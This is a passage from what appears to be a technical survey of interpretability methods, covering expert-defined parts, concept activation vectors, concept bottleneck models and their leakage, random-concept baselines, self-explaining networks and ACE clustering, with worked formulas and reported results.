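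This follows from the formula. If the group is the whole image, its overlap with an expert region equals that region's share of the image, so the maximum is the share of the largest region. A score of 0.46 therefore means that the largest region fills 46% of the image on average. The surgeons' data label every pixel as liver, gallbladder, hepatocystic triangle or background, so the largest region may often be the background.

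A program that traced every border perfectly but cut each region into four equal pieces would get a FIXScore of 0.25, because each piece covers a quarter of its region. That is well below the score for not dividing the image. Quickshift's 0.27 could therefore come from bad borders or from good borders with too many pieces. The score also counts pixels equally. Surgeons need to identify the hepatocystic triangle, a small area near the bile ducts, before they cut, but if it fills 3% of the image, finding it perfectly adds at most 0.03.

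This problem is smaller for chest X-rays because no single structure fills nearly as much of the picture. Quickshift and Segment Anything both did clearly better on these X-rays than the undivided image did.

Single words did best on both text tasks, but on politeness the rule guarantees this. It compares words with the typical meaning $c$ of each category, such as apologies or greetings, and scores a group by its average similarity to the closest category. For a group of $n$ words,

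$$\max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(w_i, c) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_c \cos(w_i, c).$$

On the left, all the words have to share one category, while on the right each word has its own closest category, so splitting a group into words can never lower the score. The results follow the expected order, with 0.69 for words, 0.64 for phrases and 0.61 for sentences. But a person who reads "Please accept my apology" would probably take it as one polite act rather than four separate signals. The emotion rule has a similar bias because it lowers the score of a group whose words are far apart in tone, which can't happen when the group is a single word.

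On the maps of matter, every method scored between 0.55 and 0.56 except CRAFT, which learns concepts from data and scored 0.40. The similarity of the other scores is again mostly due to arithmetic. If the groups cover the map without overlapping, the size-weighted average share of void and cluster pixels in the groups equals the share for the whole map, however the groups are drawn. Only the purity can vary, and it varies little if cluster pixels are rare.

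The result for astronomical objects may be the most informative, with clustering scoring 0.26 and equal slices of time at most 0.06. But the FIXScore formula does not use any model's output, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Scoring a written explanation

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which have no fixed parts to compare with an outline. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to such explanations. It kept five of the six tasks and replaced the chest X-ray task with two others, predicting cardiac arrest and predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in hospital patients.

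Ten experts settled on a list of criteria for each task. One criterion for sepsis is that it is more likely to progress rapidly in patients over 65. A language model first drafted each list from the research literature to save the experts time. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that people rarely rewrite a plausible list.

A language model then scores each explanation in four steps. It breaks the text into separate claims, merging repetitions. It discards claims that have no basis in the input or do not help explain the answer. It groups the remaining claims by the criteria they relate to. Finally, it rates each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Each claim gets the highest rating among its groups, and discarded claims get 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

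Suppose an explanation for a high risk of sepsis mentions a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. If the first two together match a criterion completely, they get 1 each. The age gets 0 because it matches no criterion, and the distress gets 0 if the record does not mention it. The explanation scores 2/4 = 0.5. An explanation that mentioned only the temperature and heart rate would score 1, so the score penalises irrelevant claims but not the omission of important ones.

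Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available in January 2026, with 100 examples per task. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for emotion and from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. The experts checked 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the automatic ratings, though this agreement required extra work on the prompts for the medical tasks.

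A model could still get a high score by repeating what textbooks say about sepsis, even if it reached its answer another way. The score measures whether an explanation sounds right to an expert, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility.

### Letting people draw or group the parts

Experts can also supply the parts directly. In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), users outline an area of an image or upload an outline. The software then divides the inside and the outside into superpixels separately, so that none crosses the outline, and runs LIME on the result. Users can also recolour, enlarge, move or remove the outlined area and see how the prediction changes.

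Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes and is right 64.6% of the time. It gave one lesion a 55% chance of being a common mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, it gave a 99.8% chance of benign keratosis, a harmless growth. Removing the hairs from the picture lowered the chance of a mole to 34% and made melanoma, a dangerous cancer, the most likely class. The hairs are not part of the lesion, so a doctor would want to know that they affect the prediction. The superpixel scores alone would not have shown whether colour, shape or something else was responsible.

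When noise was added to ten images of handwritten digits, the explanations changed less with hand-drawn outlines than with automatic ones. The test's design partly explains this, because the hand-drawn outlines stayed fixed while the noise changed the automatic ones. In a study with 20 people, participants valued being able to choose their own superpixels but disagreed on whether editing the image made a model's weaknesses easier to find.

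Hryniewska and colleagues admit that people will not mark something they do not expect to matter, such as a lesion they have overlooked. LIMEcraft still scores the unmarked area, but it draws the boundaries there automatically. It could therefore group an unmarked identification code on a scanned invoice with the surrounding paper, as SLIC did.

Tables and lists of symptoms need grouping rather than drawing. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, take such groups as an input to their method, which measures the weight of evidence for a hypothesis $h$:

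$$\mathrm{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \bar h)}.$$

Here $e$ is a piece of evidence and $\bar h$ means that $h$ is false. If a fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, its weight is $\log 2$, and observing it doubles the odds of flu. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to 18%. To explain a model, the method uses the model's predictions as the hypotheses, not the true diagnoses.

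When there are several groups of features, the method adds them one at a time and weighs each given those before it. This avoids the problem with the name and the address. If one group splits into two, the two pieces' weights add up exactly to the original group's, and no other group's weight changes if the order stays the same. However, the weights depend on the order. If a patient's record contains two nearly identical temperature readings, the first gets almost all the weight. The method also needs the probability of each group of features given the earlier ones, which is hard to estimate for images. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, but then the two readings would count double.

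Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave the tool to ten machine learning practitioners, along with a model that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. The participants had no clear preference between explanations by feature group and by single feature, and all switched between the two. They found that groups gave an overview and single features the details. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted the groups because the groups seemed to have been generated automatically, although the researchers had made them by hand.

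### Cells instead of pixels

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at cells and tissue, so a heat map of pixels suits them poorly. *Towards Explainable Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (2020) argues that these maps don't capture how cells are arranged and have no connection to the reasoning that pathology guidelines recommend.

Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, therefore changed the model's input as well as the explanation. They used 4,391 images of breast tissue, averaging 3.9 million pixels and 1,468 cell nuclei each. A segmentation network finds the nuclei, and the software links each one to its close neighbours to form a graph. A second network then classifies the graph as benign, atypical or malignant, and the explanation scores each nucleus.

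This largely removes the gap between the parts in the explanation and the parts the model receives, because the classifier never receives the full image. Some gap remains because the description of each nucleus comes from a square patch around it, so a high score could be due to something next to the nucleus. If the segmentation network misses a nucleus, the explanation cannot include it.

Knowing which nuclei matter also doesn't show which of their properties matter. *SCALE* (2026) notes the same problem with attention maps of whole slides, which show where the evidence is but not which tissue features drive the prediction. Jaume and colleagues measured the size, shape, variation in shape, density and colour texture of the highest-scoring nuclei, and checked which of these differed most between classes. They then asked three pathologists to rank the same five properties by usefulness for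 telling the classes apart.

For benign versus malignant tissue, three of the four scoring methods agreed somewhat with the pathologists, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.58. The fourth had a correlation of −0.49, so even parts that pathologists recognise at once can have scores that make no sense to them. For benign versus atypical tissue, the correlations were close to zero. The network was also less accurate on this distinction, at 77% compared with 90% for benign versus malignant. All these correlations are rough because each is based on only five properties.

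Nuclei are not always the right parts. *A Survey on Graph-Based Deep Learning for Computational Histopathology* (2021) points out that cells alone do not capture the larger architecture of tissue, and that important regions may contain more than cells. *Hierarchical Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (2021) uses nuclei as the lower level of parts and regions such as connective tissue, dead tissue and the hollow space inside a duct as the upper level.

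### Cost and disagreement

Experts' time is expensive. Havaldar and colleagues cite one study in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses, and another that took four weeks to interview 11 astronomers. Jin and colleagues consider outlines too expensive to collect in the numbers needed for training, so they use them only for testing. Criteria written once per task are far cheaper than outlines drawn for every image, but a person or a model then has to apply them to each case. T-FIX uses a language model for this.

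Experts also disagree, and they may disagree more as the parts get finer. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which evaluates images of what a pathology model has learned, reports agreement of 0.82 for broad groups of cancers but only 0.11 for subclasses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the drop partly to real ambiguity in the tissue. If so, consulting more experts would not produce a single correct set of fine-grained parts.

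Havaldar and colleagues' solution is to let each hospital or expert score explanations by their own criteria. This is reasonable for a tool that serves one group of users, but it works less well for comparing models, because a model's rank may depend on whose criteria were used. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids relying on experts' judgement of brain tumour slides by comparing the regions a model attends to with separate measurements of gene activity in the same tissue. However, a pathologist may find a pattern of gene activity harder to use than a cell.

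### When the model uses other cues

A deeper objection is that a model may be accurate because of cues that experts do not use. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between how often a model was right and how well its explanations matched the experts' criteria, so one cannot infer good performance from expert-sounding reasons, or the reverse. This does not prove that the models used cues the experts don't, since the explanations may not be faithful.

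Such cues can be faults, like the snow behind the wolves, or discoveries. Cosmologists train networks on maps of matter partly because they do not know how to measure the relevant properties of the universe directly. A network might find a useful structure that is neither a void nor a cluster, and the FIX rule would give that structure a low score for being new. The missing dates of birth might reflect a quirk in how offices fill in forms, or they might be a real sign of which families the agency knows well. If the explanation had included only features that social workers find meaningful, it would have given nobody a reason to check which was true.

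To estimate what the experts' parts leave out, Jin and colleagues suggest that future work train a model on those parts alone and measure how much accuracy it loses compared with the original model. A large loss would show that the data contain useful information outside the experts' vocabulary. A small loss would be harder to interpret, because the original model might still be using different cues that work equally well.

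## Concepts named by people or by language models

When a sepia tone makes a model label a photograph "retro", even an expert cannot draw an outline around the tone, so an explanation can use concepts, such as "faded", as its parts instead of outlined regions. Somebody has to name each concept and show the software how to recognise it. The software may learn to recognise something else, which would then appear in the explanation under the concept's name.

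### A direction for each concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept with pictures. To find out whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. The software runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

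The next step is to measure how the zebra score responds when the activations move slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ stands for the activations that photograph $x$ produces and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score, the sensitivity is the derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

The final score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If it is positive for 90 out of 100, stripes get a score of 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of $S(x)$, so a tiny positive influence on every photograph gives the same score as a large one.

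Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removed a false result that linked dots to zebras. But the test cannot detect whether a concept has the wrong name. If most of the striped photographs show shirts, the direction may stand for clothing rather than stripes and could be just as stable. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

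The direction found for a concept depends heavily on the pictures used to build it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, built directions for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with pictures from the ADE20k collection and once with pictures from the Pascal collection. The directions detected their concepts well in both collections, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

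Two classifiers can recognise a concept equally well and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network uses it, because a network can carry the same information in several places. Suppose ceilings raise two activations together, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the score for "bedroom" depends only on $a_1$. A ceiling classifier that relies on $a_1$ gives the direction $(1, 0)$, and the bedroom score is sensitive to it. One that relies on $a_2$ gives $(0, 1)$, and the sensitivity is zero, even though both classifiers recognise ceilings perfectly.

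Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences when they fitted a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the classifier's output. "Dog" was among the five most important concepts for a corn field when they used Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the pictures, but not when they used ADE20k, where dogs appear in 0.5%. The researchers recommend using pictures that resemble the model's training data, but admit that few collections with concept labels exist.

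### Building the concepts into the model

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to use them. The first half of the model, $g$, turns an image into one score per concept, and the second half, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The scores are sufficient by design, because the model computes the answer only from them. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

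Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The model's typical error was 0.42 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44. The second task was telling apart 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The model got 19.9% of the birds wrong when they trained both halves together and 24.0% when they trained them separately, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

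Labelling the concepts lets users correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change the bone spur score, and the second half of the model then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on the X-rays to about 0.3.

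### Lists and labels from language models

Few tasks come with concept labels for every training image, so researchers began to use language models to write the list of concepts and vision-language models to apply it to the images. OpenAI's CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture matches the text.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presented a system called LaBo. For each class, it collects 500 sentences from the language model GPT-3, splits them into short phrases, and selects phrases that are varied and fit few other classes. CLIP then scores each image on every phrase. Across 11 image datasets, LaBo's accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features directly. With only one training image per class, LaBo's accuracy was 63.4% and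 the linear classifier's was 51.7%.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapted the idea to any image network. "Label-free" means nobody labels the concepts, though the training images still need class labels. The researchers asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, things commonly seen around it and its broader categories. They then deleted phrases that were too long, resembled a class name too closely, nearly duplicated another phrase, or rarely matched any training image well. The concept layer learns to imitate CLIP's scores. On ImageNet, the method produced 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network.

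The method has changed little since. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 with two of the same three questions and similar filters. Accuracy has improved along with the image networks. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reached 96.1% on a 100-class version of ImageNet with a recent image network, half a percentage point below a linear classifier on the same features. With an older network, the gap was still 12 percentage points on pictures of places.

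The labels are less dependable than the accuracy suggests. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) had several vision-language models label three image collections using the same concepts that people had already used to label them. On birds, 97% of the concepts that the object detector Grounding DINO reported were present, and it found 90% of those present. On celebrity faces, the corresponding figures for the best model, LLaVA, were 69% and 67%. On computer-drawn shapes, CLIP's were only 32% and 30%, although the concepts were simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the photographs in the models' training data. Larger models might do better, but labelling a whole training set with them costs more.

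### Replacing the concepts with nonsense

If a bottleneck relies on the meaning of its concepts to classify images, meaningless concepts should make it much less accurate. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this on the bird photographs by replacing GPT-3's descriptions with random English words. With 512 concepts, the random words worked as well as the descriptions. With 256 they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) similarly reports that, for CLIP without a bottleneck, adding random words or characters to the class names helped as much as adding GPT-written descriptions.

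Random words work in a bottleneck for the same reason that random directions passed Yeh and colleagues' test of sufficiency. Suppose an image network describes each picture with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two nonsense concepts have the scores $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $c_2 = 3z_1 - z_2$. Then

$$z_1 = \frac{c_1 + 2c_2}{7}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{3c_1 - c_2}{7},$$

so the second half of the model can recover everything that the image network computed. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove the general case. If the image network produces $d$ numbers and a bottleneck has $k$ random concepts, the average squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights $w$ is at most

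$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how widely the image features vary. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and for $k \ge d$ the error is zero.

Tapli and colleagues showed that the problem persists in common designs. They built linear bottlenecks whose concepts were random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law, and these models correctly classified more than 85% of pictures in a 100-class version of ImageNet. They propose adding a non-linear step before the concept scores, so that the two halves of the model no longer merge into a single weighted sum. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing would score 1%, so a good result with the non-linear design is still only weak evidence that the names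 fit.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts count towards each class. Their system, VLG-CBM, gets its labels from Grounding DINO, which has to draw a box around each concept it reports. With five concepts per class and CLIP's image features, it classified 59.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 18.0% for random concepts. But the limit does not always expose meaningless concepts. On birds, with an image network already trained to recognise the same species, random concepts reached 68.9%, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 53.5% for the label-free bottleneck. The network's features already separate the species, so the concepts probably add little.

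Testing with random phrases takes little effort, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes them as a baseline. Tapli and colleagues argue that every paper on bottlenecks should make such a comparison.

### Leakage

Even a concept with the right name and accurate labels can carry extra information in its score. Researchers call this leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

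Here $c_i$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's score, and $y$ is the class. $H(y)$ is the information needed to identify the class, and $I$ is how much of that information the concept supplies.

Take four equally common species of birds, two with yellow wings and two without. Identifying the species takes two bits of information, and knowing the wing colour supplies one. Now suppose the model gives these scores for "yellow wings":

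| Species | Yellow wings? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.7 |
| C | no | 0.3 |
| D | no | 0.1 |

If we count scores above 0.5 as "yes", the model is right about every wing. But the four scores also identify the species, so they supply two bits, and the leakage is $2/2 - 1/2 = 0.5$. The explanation "species A, because of the yellow wings" would be misleading, since species B has yellow wings too. If a user corrected the scores by hand, setting both yellow-winged species to exactly 1, the model could no longer tell those two species apart.

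In real models, leakage varies widely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck and 0.11 for a probabilistic version, from one training run each. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model's answer depends on the concepts. Leakage is also hard to estimate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of the estimates depends on the classifier used to make them.

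*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still classifies well must get its information some other way. In the paper's leakage tests, label-free bottlenecks leaked strongly because the final layer could predict the class from small differences between concept scores.

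Debole and colleagues compared bottlenecks with expert and automatic labels, giving each the same list of concepts. To measure leakage, they started with the concepts least related to the answer and checked whether the model's scores predicted it better than the true values did. In these results, all scales run from 0 to 1, and only for leakage is a low number good:

| Task | Bottleneck | Answers | Concepts | Leakage |
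|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill among drawn shapes | expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Gender of celebrities | expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Species of birds | expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
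| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The label-free bottleneck's answers were nearly as good as the expert version's on the shapes and the birds, and better on the faces, but its concepts were much worse in every case. Several concept scores are below 0.5, which on this measure would normally mean worse than guessing, so the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. Expert labels did not prevent leakage either, and on birds the expert version leaked the most of the three versions.

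The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each score to yes or no before it is passed to the second half of the model. This removes the leakage entirely in the example with the yellow wings. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc version of a more general principle, training each concept's score to keep only the information about that concept. Rounding works less well when the concepts are inaccurate, because ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 different codes even when they are wrong, more than enough to distinguish 200 species.

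All such remedies are harder to apply when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in their song, no list of visible features will separate them, so a model without leakage has to guess. Some designs avoid the loss of accuracy by giving the second half of the model extra information from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that such a bypass is a direct route for leakage. Debole and colleagues add that it is unclear whether leakage is always worth avoiding, since in some settings it has made models more robust to corrections.

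### How many concepts people can use

A bottleneck with thousands of concepts is no easier to read than a heat map with thousands of pixels. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle in a study of 125 people recruited online. Each participant looked at ten photographs, ticked the listed concepts that were present, and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images instead of concepts.

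| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 s | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 s | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 s | 64% |
| Example images | – | 12 s | 60% |

With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked a larger share of them. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. This limit mostly reflects people's patience, since they guessed the model's answer about as well with 32 concepts as with 8. More discouragingly, explanations with any number of concepts were barely better than the example images, which took less time.

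The limit applies to the concepts in one explanation, so a long list can still work if each class uses only a few. Oikarinen and colleagues' models use 25 to 35 per class, which is near the limit. Showing only the strongest few after training can leave out concepts that affect the model's answers. When Srivastava and colleagues cut a label-free bird model down to its five strongest concepts per class, 49% of its answers changed. The figure was 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with a limit of five per class.

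A shorter list can also work for the whole task. Yan and colleagues searched GPT-3's descriptions for the most useful concepts. Using the same 32 concepts for all 200 species, they classified 60% of the birds correctly. Accuracy was only about 10% when they picked the 32 from concepts that people had labelled by hand.

### When the name fits

A model uses a named concept if the concept's score follows the concept even when the things that usually accompany it are missing, and if changing the score changes the answer accordingly. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that either condition holds.

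The first condition may not hold. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises the fixtures first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well linear classifiers could recognise concepts from a network's features, using a measure that adjusts for how common each item is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed to explain. Bathrooms scored 43%, toilets 40% and showers 19%. Features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. Such a network may well recognise the room as a whole first, and the shower later or not at all.

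The bird bottlenecks could likewise infer the concepts from the species. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, to remove labelling errors. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow and giving the label that all crows share, even in a photograph where the wings are hidden.

Changing an image's background helps to separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%. The background was less useful for predicting concepts because each concept had appeared with many species, and so against many backgrounds. But the bottleneck models' error rates were still high, so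 they had probably learned to rely partly on the background too.

Correcting scores by hand tests the second condition. The arthritis model passed, since its errors shrank when true values replaced its own scores. Koh and colleagues trained another version to give the grade much more weight than the concepts, and that version got slightly worse after the same correction. Its scores had the same names, but the second half of the model had learned to use them as measures of something else.

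Concept activation vectors don't allow such correction, because the network never had to keep its concepts separate. The best evidence for them comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with printed captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong from one network to the next. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The concept scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from the same kind of network picked the more important concept 52% of the time, which is about chance.

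Outside such experiments, a model's mistakes can provide a check. Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades eye damage from diabetes. For mild cases, it was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate cases, and it did often grade mild cases as moderate.

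## Parts learned from data, and whether data can settle them

A list of named concepts includes only those that someone thought to name, and few people would think to test whether a network recognises basketball by the players' jerseys. An algorithm can instead learn parts from data, to be named afterwards. It can do this while the model is being trained, or it can analyse a trained network by grouping pieces of images or splitting the activations into a few recurring components.

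### Networks that learn their own parts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the weighted sum that LIME uses as a surrogate, but make it the model itself:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly part $i$ is present in the input, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the importance of that part for this input. The paper calls these parts "interpretable atoms". Neural networks compute both $h_i(x)$ and $\theta_i(x)$. The explanation is the list of parts with their weights $\theta_i(x)$.

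The formula alone guarantees nothing. With a single part that equals 1 for every input, $\theta_1$ could be any network at all, and the explanation would only repeat the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want the weights to stay nearly constant around each input, as they would in an ordinary weighted sum. If they were exactly constant, the slope of $f$ would equal the weights times the slopes of the parts. Training penalises the difference,

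$$\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \rVert,$$

where $J_h(x)$ contains the slopes of all the parts. In the example with the constant part, $J_h$ is zero, so the penalty is the slope of $f$ itself and the trick no longer pays.

The parts have to meet three requirements. Fidelity means that they preserve the relevant information in the input. To enforce it, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make $h$ the first half of an autoencoder, whose second half has to reconstruct the input from the parts. Diversity means that a few parts with little overlap are enough to describe an input. A penalty that pushes most of the $h_i$ towards zero encourages this. Grounding means that a person can immediately see what a part stands for. To make this possible, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the training examples in which each part is strongest. They choose these examples after training, which only takes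 fidelity and diversity into account, so nothing in training prevents the network from learning parts that nobody can interpret.

The model can also use information from the input that the parts don't contain. In a concept bottleneck the answer depends only on the concept scores, but here the network that computes the weights sees the whole input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave that network most of the model's capacity. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the parts are enough to determine the answer, and much of the computation may go into the weights.

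The network classified 98.7% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest stability penalty and 99.1% without one. One of its parts seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, as in a 7. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues describe rebuilding the method from scratch as graduate students. They reached similar accuracy, but the stability penalty reduced it considerably more than the original paper reported. They also had trouble finding explanations that made sense, and the ones they found were not typical. They do not conclude that the original results were wrong, since many details can affect such an experiment. They also criticize showing the examples with the highest scores as arbitrary, because the examples with the lowest scores might suggest a different meaning. When they swapped in an autoencoder that encourages independent parts, some parts became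 readable, such as the width and slant of a digit, but others still overlapped.

*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) reports a somewhat better result. It compared five parts that such a network had learned from digits with four concepts that people had named: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. Three of the parts matched the loop, the vertical line and the horizontal line. The other two matched none of the four concepts. They could be meaningless or stand for something the list left out, and the comparison doesn't show which.

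The parts can also be unstable. The formal condition behind the penalty is

$$\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert$$

for inputs $x$ close to $x_0$. It limits how fast the weights may change relative to the parts, but the parts themselves may change as fast as they like. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They slightly altered an image of a 9 so that the network still answered "9" but its parts looked like those of a 2. Over the whole test set, altered images typically ended up closer to some image of a different digit, measured by their parts, than ordinary images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. Ordinary noise may do far less damage than a deliberate attack. Even so, a user who receives the explanation has no way of knowing that it describes the wrong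 digit's strokes.

In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) adapted the idea to images harder than digits, and report that they kept most or all of the accuracy of an ordinary network. Each part can count only for a class, against it or not at all, and a class uses about five parts on average. This makes the rule for a class short enough to read, but a person still has to work out what each part represents.

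### Sorting pieces of images

Most networks are already trained when somebody asks for an explanation. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, divides the methods for finding concepts in a trained network into clustering and factorisation.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the best-known clustering method. To explain how a network recognises police vans, ACE takes 50 photographs of police vans and divides each into superpixels three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The coarse pieces may contain whole objects and the fine ones textures. ACE enlarges every piece to the size of a full photograph, runs it through the network and records the activations in one of the later layers. It then groups the pieces into 25 clusters with similar activations, keeps the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each, and drops clusters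 that are too small or whose pieces come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a concept. ACE measures its importance with Kim and colleagues' concept activation score, using the cluster's pieces instead of hand-picked pictures.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. When they removed the five most important concepts from new pictures, the network misclassified more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, so it needed the pieces but not their arrangement.

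Thirty people then tried to pick out the one image in six that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled. This is good evidence that ACE's concepts are coherent, although ACE had already discarded the pieces that fitted their cluster least well. When participants described a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

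The number of concepts is also partly up to the analyst. ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all important. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network treats them differently or whether they should be merged. The concepts also depend on the layer chosen, because earlier layers group image pieces by colour and texture and later ones by object. Since every concept is a set of image pieces, ACE cannot find properties of the whole picture, such as symmetry.

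### Splitting activations into ingredients

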